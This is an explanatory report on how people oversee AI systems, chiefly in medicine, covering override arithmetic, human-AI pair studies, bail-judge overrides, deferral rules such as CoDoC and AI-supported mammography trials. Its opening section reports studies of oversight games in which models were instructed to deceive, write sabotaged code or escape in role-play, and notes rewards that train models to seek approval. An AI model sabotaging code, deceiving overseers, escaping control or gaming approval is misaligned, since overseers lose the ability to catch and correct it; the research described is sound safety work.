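| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Even the highest figure is below 52%, and a debate judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew, although in debate it levelled off near 50%.

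These estimates already assume that developers would oversee the strongest system in stages if that helped. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Burns and colleagues used a similar chain of intermediate models for chess. However, every stage has to succeed. If the overall gap is 400 points and neither side has an advantage in the game, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed less than 6% of the time.

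Overseeing in several steps helps when the game favours the overseer. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each and about 58% together. Developers would benefit from looking for forms of oversight in which a more capable overseer improves faster than a more capable opponent. Debate had this property in the tests, since stronger judges did better but stronger debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, the opponent gained more, mainly because stronger models were better at writing sabotage that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

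The percentages are rough extrapolations from lines fitted to models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had to instruct those models to deceive. Pretending to escape in a role-play is also much easier than escaping. A medical system that makes unintentional mistakes may be easier to oversee than an opponent trying to win, so the figures don't predict how often a physician would catch its errors.

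### Oversight as a contract

Economists have long studied a similar problem between employers and employees. In the standard principal–agent model, an employer (the principal) cannot see how hard an employee (the agent) works, so it ties pay to a result it can see. The employee then has a reason to improve that result, whether or not it reflects good work. In AI training, the developer is the principal, the model is the agent and the reward is the pay. Rewarding a rater's approval therefore trains the model to get approval, which may not reflect good work.

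*Minimal Oversight* (2026) applies this model to AI systems and adds the problem that an overseer who corrects a system's work can leave others with less information about the system. For instance, if a physician fixes the system's reports before the hospital sees them, the hospital can't tell how often the system was wrong.

The physician also needs a reason to check carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that motivating human overseers can become harder and more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Modern systems fail rarely but unpredictably, so an overseer who stops paying attention will usually get away with it.

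The cost of getting a physician to check an AI system's readings can rise as the system improves. Suppose checking a reading takes effort that the physician values at $2, and a careful check catches any error. The hospital sees only whether the final reading was right, and pays her a bonus if it was. If the system is right 90% of the time, checking raises her chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to justify the effort. If the system is right 99% of the time, checking adds only one point, so the bonus must be at least $200. The hospital pays this bonus on every correct reading, including the 99% that needed no correction.

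Paying only for errors she catches would be much cheaper. At 99% accuracy, a $200 payment for each caught error would average $2 per reading. But the hospital would need to know which of her objections were right. Wen and colleagues could pay their story raters $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one because they already had the answers.

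## When an expert's override improves on a more accurate system

A physician can improve on a system that is more accurate than she is, provided she overrules it mostly when it is wrong. Suppose she overrides a share h of the cases where the system is wrong and her own reading is right, and a share f of the cases where the system is right and her own reading is wrong. Overrides counted in h correct errors and overrides counted in f add them, so accuracy rises only if:

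h × (cases where only she is right) > f × (cases where only the system is right)

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no X-rays, the system is 90% accurate, the physician is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. She is right on 80 of the system's 100 errors and wrong on 180 of its 900 correct readings. The two agree on the other 740 X-rays, so she has nothing to override there, even on the 20 where both are wrong. Her overrides help only if h, the share of those 80 errors she overrides, is more than 180/80, or 2.25, times f, the share of those 180 correct readings she overrides.

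If the system improves to 97% and the physician doesn't, she is right on only 24 of its 30 errors and wrong on 194 of its 970 correct readings, so h now has to be about eight times f. The table shows how four patterns of overriding would affect the results with each system.

| Physician's pattern | h | f | Accuracy with the 90% system | Accuracy with the 97% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0% | 0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
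| Overrides selectively | 50% | 10% | 92.2% | 96.3% |
| Overrides less selectively | 50% | 30% | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| Overrides at every disagreement | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The selective physician corrects 40 of the 90% system's errors and adds 18, a net gain of 22 films. Overriding the 97% system in the same way, the physician corrects 12 errors and adds about 19, a net loss of about 7. A hospital that finds its physicians' overrides helpful therefore can't assume they will still help after the next upgrade.

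The less selective physician catches as many errors but also rejects 54 correct readings from the 90% system, so she does more harm than good. A physician who decided by coin toss which disagreements to override would have equal h and f and would make either system worse.

Shared mistakes make the condition harder to meet. If the physician misreads half of the films that the 90% system gets wrong, instead of a fifth, she is right on only 50 of them. Since she still makes 200 errors in total, the other 150 fall on films that the system reads correctly, so h must be more than three times f.

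### Knowing something the system doesn't

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would succeed in training. The formulas usually did at least as well as the experts.

Meehl also described a case where an expert should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and someone who knows him has just learned that he broke his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one means he won't go. Researchers still call such a fact a "broken leg".

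An AI system that sees only a wrist X-ray might report a new fracture when the physician knows from the patient's record that the injury is old. Suppose she overrides the 90% system only when she has a fact like this. She does so on 20 of the 1,000 films and is right on 18 of them. Her h is 18/80, or 22.5%, her f is 2/180, or about 1%, and accuracy rises to 91.6%. That is less than the selective physician achieved, but because her h is about 20 times her f, the same h and f would still slightly improve a 97% system.

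Economists use "private information" to mean facts that the expert has and the system lacks. It is the most plausible source of a high h alongside a low f, because it can help the physician identify the system's likely errors even if she is no better at reading films. Physicians have less of it as developers give systems access to patients' records. Experts may also treat a fact as decisive when it isn't. A physician who overrides the system because a patient "looks well" has private information, but it may be weak evidence about whether the wrist is fractured.

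### Experiments with human–AI pairs

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a physician who can override an AI does.

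The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A positive g in the table means the pair did better than whichever of the two was better alone.

| Experiments | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
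| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Human-AI pairs did better than people working alone (effect size g = 0.64). When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, the pair's performance usually fell between the two.

Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis discusses, show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. If their errors were independent, people would have been right on about 149 of the AI's errors in every 1,000 reviews and wrong on about 329 of its correct answers, so h had to be at least 2.2 times f for the pair to match the AI. It was evidently lower, because the pair made 40 more errors per 1,000 than the AI did. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the pair 90%. With independent errors, someone who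 always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 95%, so these participants chose very well.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. That would explain both results, although the meta-analysis doesn't test it. It would also be a problem for a physician supervising a system that outperforms her, because choosing when to override it would depend on the skill in which she is weaker.

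The average of −0.54 is a poor forecast for any one hospital, because almost all of the variation between results (98%) reflected something other than chance. Pairing people with AI reduced performance on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which made up about 85% of the results. On tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19), though it could be due to chance. Many participants were students or paid online workers. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence, made no significant difference.

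Most of these systems predated modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost no overlap between the two sets of studies. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, across 420 papers) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and humans checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results were much like those of the earlier analysis, despite the different method and newer systems.

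These averages count every error equally, or accept whatever measure the original researchers chose. Suppose missing a fracture does five times as much harm as a false alarm. The physician should then change "no fracture" to "fracture" whenever she puts the chance of a fracture above one in six, even though most of those overrides may be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including people may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very damaging errors.

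#### Whether people can learn when to override

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind it and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case.

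Pairs did somewhat better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when participants also saw the AI's explanations, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help people only after they have seen enough outcomes to know which explanations to believe.

None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else in the experiments could account for the difference. The estimate for explanations with feedback also rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. The idea would be hard to apply in medicine, because a physician may not learn for months, if ever, whether her override was right.

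#### Pairs in medicine

Results from clinical studies are broadly consistent with the wider evidence. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found no advantage for physician–AI teams over AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which attributes the review to Liu and colleagues, adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

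*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports more favourable results. Most of the 140 studies it reviews, published up to October 2025, found benefits for human–AI teams. The two reviews needn't conflict, since a team can outperform clinicians alone and still fall short of the AI, as physicians with AI did in the 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues. The 140 studies also defined effectiveness inconsistently and mostly measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

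The randomised study by Wu and colleagues may help explain why physicians gain so little. When they measurably used GPT-5.4, they exchanged messages with it an average of 1.8 times, and the number of messages didn't predict how well they did. Longer conversations alone may therefore not close the gap.

### Radiologists and the same shadow

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how experts combine an AI's prediction with what they already know. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist read some X-rays with an AI's predictions and some without, and some with the patient's clinical history and some without. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but never received the history, so radiologists who had it could use information the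 AI lacked, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

The patient's history could matter a great deal, because a cloudy patch on the film might be pus, fluid or blood. A persistent cough makes infection more likely, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

Most of the radiologists read films from a different set of patients under each condition. Others read films from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, so that the researchers could see how one person's opinion of the same film changed. They waited at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier prediction. Some radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy.

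The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident. Showing radiologists the clinical history did improve their accuracy.

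Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes in how radiologists combined evidence. They described a radiologist's final opinion with a formula that uses odds, the chance that the disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(her own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would set the weight on the AI's evidence (b) and the weight on her own opinion (d) both to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what she has already seen. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, so b was smaller than d. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had seen.

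Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%. The AI's prediction is three times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. But the prediction is based mostly on the same shadow, so among patients with that shadow it is only 1.1 times as likely. The correct final estimate is 42%. If she treats the prediction as new evidence, she arrives at 67%. If she also gives it only half the weight that new evidence would deserve, she arrives at 54%, which still changes her answer from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia". In that case she trusts the AI too little but is still misled by it, because she counts the shadow twice.

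Agarwal and colleagues' analysis shows that a radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still benefit from it, though less than she could. Some of her decisions get worse because she counts the same shadow twice, once from her own reading and once from the AI's. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct only the underweighting, which is the less damaging mistake, and could make the double counting worse. Since the radiologists in the experiment made both mistakes, the researchers would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it.

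The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had read the clinical history as well as the X-ray. Access to the same history could have brought participants closer to the panel even where the panel was wrong. But the results were similar with other versions of the standard. The AI dates from 2019, and radiologists would have less to add to a system that could read the history too.

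### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Laboratory studies can't show how experts override a system they have worked with for years. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies real overrides by bail judges in a large US East Coast city. The judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. An algorithm scores both risks from facts such as age and previous arrests, then recommends release or detention. Judges see the scores and often overrule the recommendation.

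A lenient judge will release more people than the algorithm recommends, and more of them will miss court or be arrested again, even if she ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm ranked safest would have done so, her choices led to two additional missed court dates or arrests.

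Some of those 80 will have been in jail, however, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated this from defendants who had other judges. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so the researchers could see how a risk group behaved when free by looking at a judge who released nearly everyone in it.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to override at random. Overriding made decisions less accurate than the algorithm's for 90% of the judges, while the other 10% outperformed the algorithm.

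Those successful judges overruled the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups of judges had similar politics and years of experience, but the successful ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court or hospital that relied on override counts or seniority would not have identified such experts.

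The most likely difference between the judges is how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also reacted more strongly to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct among those they released did not detectably fall.

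Broken legs thus occurred in both groups' cases, but only one group could recognise them. The estimates depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to defendants who stayed in jail, although several extrapolation methods gave similar results. Judges might also have pursued aims the law doesn't allow, in which case they weren't necessarily bad at predicting risk. The algorithm was a simple points system, which left the judges more room to improve on it than a physician might have with a system that reads the whole medical record.

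Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other settings. Managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires. When physicians departed from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, differences in how patients responded to treatment usually didn't justify it. But physicians and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

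### When a good system starts to fail

A hospital may want physicians to keep the right to override a reliable system in case it breaks down. A software fault or a change in the patient population could cut its accuracy from 90% to 50%. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* to see whether anyone would notice.

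The paper refers to its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents practising under supervision, and 11 were experienced physicians. They listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that displayed its own answer. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its answers so that it got worse in four steps, each covering ten recordings.

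| Recordings | The AI's errors | AI accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 false alarm | 90% | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | 60% | Above the AI's, below their own unassisted accuracy |
| 21–30 | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | 50% | Above the AI's, below their own unassisted accuracy |
| 31–40 | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 0% | 58.3%, below their own unassisted accuracy |

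In the last ten recordings, the picture on the screen and the sound also came from two different patients, as an extra sign that something was seriously wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing and recommend it to stop people from adopting a machine's answer without thinking. It also let the researchers measure how accurate these participants were without help. That accuracy didn't change significantly over the four steps, so harder recordings don't explain the decline.

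While the AI was working well, participants' overrides lowered accuracy. Accepting all of its first ten answers would have scored 90%, but participants averaged 81.5%. They must have rejected an average of between 0.9 and 1.9 of its nine correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

Once the AI had deteriorated, participants' overrides improved on its answers, but participants would have done better without the AI. It was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, yet participants still ended up with its answer about 42% of the time.

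Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's didn't help. In the last ten recordings, people who did so were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group and only ten recordings, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first protects against a failing system.

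Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

People who answered before seeing the AI's answer to each recording also became less confident in their own answers, although they remained just as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeatedly disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If they are right, advertising a system's accuracy could make the people who are supposed to catch its failures doubt their own judgment.

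Real failures would usually be less obvious than this one, and a busy clinic has more distractions than a quiet room. On the other hand, a physician at the bedside could examine the patient, whereas these participants had only a recording and a few details such as age group and sex. Many were also inexperienced, although the researchers found the same pattern after allowing for experience. Because the AI always got worse in the same order, the study can't fully separate the effect of its decline from the effect of time. It also can't show how much of the result in the last ten recordings came from the mismatched pictures.

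Schlicker and colleagues distinguish two standards for successful oversight. A physician working with an AI could be expected to do better than the AI alone, or merely no worse than the physician alone. Their participants did not outperform the AI when it was good, and they did worse than they did unassisted when it was bad. They recommend that hospitals and developers monitor systems for faults across many patients, because no physician sees enough cases to reliably notice a gradual change.

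### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and deskilling

Three well-known problems with human oversight affect h and f in different ways. Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, lowers both. In the extreme case both are zero, and the physician's review wastes time but doesn't reduce accuracy while the system works. This becomes dangerous when the system fails, because errors become common and she no longer catches them.

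*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) measured how often physicians reject wrong advice. The study gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, two of which were wrong. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong suggestions and another 28% got both cases wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% got both wrong. Some would have made the same mistakes without advice, and the study had no unassisted group to show how many. But the spread between individuals resembles that among the bail judges, and years of experience didn't predict who would be misled.

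The work and risk of overruling an AI tool can have the same effect as automation bias. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who believes a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, but if she overrules it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and accept the blame if the tool was right. A physician in that position may let an answer stand even though she recognises that it is wrong.

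Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when people know it is more accurate, raises both h and f. Suppose the physician with the 90% system overrides it on 80% of the errors she could correct, but also on 60% of the correct readings she disagrees with. In 1,000 readings, she fixes 64 errors and adds 108, so accuracy falls to 85.6%. She catches more errors than the selective physician did, and a review of her successes alone would make her look like an excellent overseer. She still lowers accuracy because she has many more chances to overturn a correct reading than to fix an error.

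Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies find algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. But experts' opinions of a system may not match how they use it. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the AI-labelled advice as worse, yet the label made no significant difference to their diagnostic accuracy. A hospital that wants to know whether its physicians distrust a system should therefore look at their decisions instead of asking them.

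Deskilling, the loss of an expert's own ability through reliance on a machine, also makes the condition harder to meet. If the physician's unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, she is right on 70 of the 90% system's errors and wrong on 270 of its correct readings. The required ratio of h to f rises from 2.25 to almost 3.9. Even if she stays as selective as before, with an h of 50% and an f of 10%, the net gain from her overrides falls from 22 films to eight. She would probably become less selective too, because she would be worse at recognising which of her disagreements to trust.

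The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Schlicker and colleagues cite. After doctors at several centres began using AI to help find growths in the bowel, they became less successful at finding them in procedures without it. The study was observational, so other changes at those centres could have contributed. Still, it suggests that a hospital can't rely for years on a single measurement of its doctors' skill taken before it introduced an AI system.

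Requiring physicians to record their own answer before they see the AI's might slow this loss of skill, since they would keep practising. Schlicker and colleagues raise that possibility, although the method didn't improve accuracy in their experiment. The method would also add time for every patient, and nobody has yet shown that it preserves enough skill to justify that time.

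## Dividing cases between the AI and the expert, and auditing the rest

A hospital can decide in advance which cases an AI system settles alone and which go to a physician, then audit a random sample of the cases she never saw. This is an alternative to showing her every output and relying on her to overrule the wrong ones. Researchers call the assignment of cases deferral, because the system defers to the expert on the cases she receives.

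### A simple deferral rule

The rule compares the system's chance of being right about a case with the physician's, and takes account of the cost of her time. The case goes to the physician if:

(her chance of being right − the system's chance) × cost of an error > cost of her reading

Nobody knows these chances for a single X-ray, but a hospital can estimate them for groups of X-rays. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The hospital can sort past X-rays with known outcomes into bands by score, then count how often the system was right in each band and how often the physician was. The table gives invented counts for the 90% system and the 80% physician.

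| System's confidence | Films | System right | Physician right | Who reads them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 679 (97%) | 574 (82%) | System |
| Medium | 200 | 160 (80%) | 156 (78%) | System |
| Low | 100 | 61 (61%) | 70 (70%) | Physician |

Together, the physician and the system get 909 films right, nine more than the system alone. Both are less accurate on the low-confidence films than on the others, but the system's accuracy falls further.

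Suppose an error costs $500 and a radiologist's reading costs $20. Sending the radiologist a low-confidence film raises the chance of a right answer by nine percentage points, which is worth $45, so the hospital should send it. If a backlog raised the real cost of a reading to $60, the AI should decide those films itself too, even though the radiologist is better at them.

The selective physician described earlier reached 92.2% by overriding the same system, so deferral can do worse than a good overseer. But her job is much easier under deferral, because she reads 100 films instead of 1,000 and never has to work out when the system is wrong. She can also read them without seeing the system's answer, so she can't count the same shadow twice, once in the film and again in the answer.

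If an upgrade raised the system's accuracy on low-confidence films to 75%, the expert would no longer be more accurate than the system in any confidence band, and the rule would assign her no films. The audit would then be the hospital's main check on the system.

### Learning to defer, and CoDoC

Computer scientists call the automated version of this method learning to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces it to *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras and colleagues, and to a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag. Some methods train the AI and the deferral rule together. Others leave the AI unchanged and learn only when to pass its cases to an expert. This suits hospitals because regulation or licensing may prevent them from altering a diagnostic product.

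Google researchers took the second approach with CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. CoDoC learns from past cases that include the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision, and the result of a later biopsy or laboratory test (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*). It estimates how common each score is among patients with and without the disease, separately for those the clinicians flagged and those they cleared. Once the hospital has chosen how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, CoDoC can calculate whether the AI or the clinicians would do better at a given score.

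Few past patients have cancer, so the raw counts leave the boundaries uncertain. Suppose only the clinician was right about three cases with scores of 0.31, 0.34 and 0.38, and only the AI was right about cases at 0.25 and 0.45. A deferral band could start anywhere between 0.25 and 0.31, end anywhere between 0.38 and 0.45, and fit these cases equally well. CoDoC smooths the counts across neighbouring scores, which produces a single set of boundaries.

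The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists had read each scan, with a third opinion in some cases. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC either to reduce false alarms or to find more cancers.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
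| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first radiologist, fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with first radiologist, more cancers found | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, more cancers found | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The AI was slightly more accurate than the first radiologist on both measures, but sending that radiologist about 15% of the scans cut false alarms from 61 to 35 per 1,000 women without cancer. The combination still found almost as many cancers. An expert who is less accurate overall can therefore improve a system if a rule selects which cases she reads.

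In its main comparison, the paper reports 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians than with double reading. The specificities in the table imply a reduction in false positives closer to 20%.

Other tests were less conclusive. On one set of American mammograms, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers. In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no rule based on confidence scores could have produced a significant improvement. A score is useful for deferral only if it helps predict when the clinician will do better than the AI.

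All of these tests used old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. The radiologists had made their decisions while reading every scan, so the results don't show how they would perform if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

Researchers have since applied the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at early scarring. Dividing the cases reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

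Recent theoretical work deals with the cost of experts. A hospital with five specialists and 10,000 training cases would need 50,000 assessments to learn how well each specialist handles each case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes a way to choose which assessments to request. Under favourable assumptions, the number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases require about twice as many assessments. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies experts with limited capacity, where the downside of deferring a case depends on how busy they are.

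### Mammography and the MASAI trial

Breast screening is the best-tested use of AI to allocate experts' time. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although few of the women screened have cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

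The table combines the detection rates given in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026).

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
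| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The final analysis was mainly meant to check that this saving had not led to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, and the 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, was entirely below that limit.

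Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, with 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the group without AI. Chance could easily explain a difference of 11. The trial is good evidence that AI support didn't cause a large increase in interval cancers, but weak evidence that it reduced them.

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the interval cancer rate was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably wouldn't have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may have helped some women, but some of the tumours may have been harmless. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The higher sensitivity doesn't show whether the additional detections were beneficial, because finding a harmless tumour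 also raises sensitivity.

The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from allocating the readings and how much from marking suspicious areas. Even so, many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that the Capital Region of Denmark has used AI to choose between single and double reading since November 2021. A British trial called EDITH will cover 700,000 women, according to The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*.

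### Scans that no radiologist reads

A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial didn't test what happens when the AI clears a woman by itself. Dembrower and colleagues explored this in 2020 using Swedish records. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes how they assigned the lowest-scoring scans to a "no radiologist" stream and selected women with high scores for further assessment, even if two radiologists had cleared them. They estimated that AI could halve the radiologists' work.

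A much larger Norwegian study suggests how many cancers such a policy might miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70% of scans with the lowest AI scores. Those scans included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (1.8%), or about one for every 6,650 scans that would go unread. They also included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%), which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists hadn't detected those 625 cancers at screening either, so their reading had not helped those women. The AI therefore gave low scores to many of the cancers that radiologists missed.

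A Spanish study of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024 tested the policy in a working screening programme (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). Under the AI strategy, low-risk scans counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Compared with standard double reading, the workload fell by 63.6% and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate also rose, from 48 to 55 per 1,000, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer found.

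The extra cancers came from scans that radiologists read with AI support, because the AI had classified the unread scans as normal. A higher detection rate therefore can't show whether clearing the unread scans was safe. Checking that requires following the women whose scans nobody read and counting the cancers that appear later.

AI has gone further in screening for diabetic eye disease, where a system has worked without a specialist rereading the images. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 people in which the system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. It met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration.

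### Where deferral breaks

A confidence score can be wrong. For example, a system might report 97% confidence on films where it is right only 78% of the time. A hospital that took the score literally would leave those films to the system, even though a physician would be right on 82% of them. CoDoC avoids part of this problem by learning from outcomes how often the system has been right at each score. But a rule based on the score alone still can't separate a confident mistake from the correct answers that received the same score.

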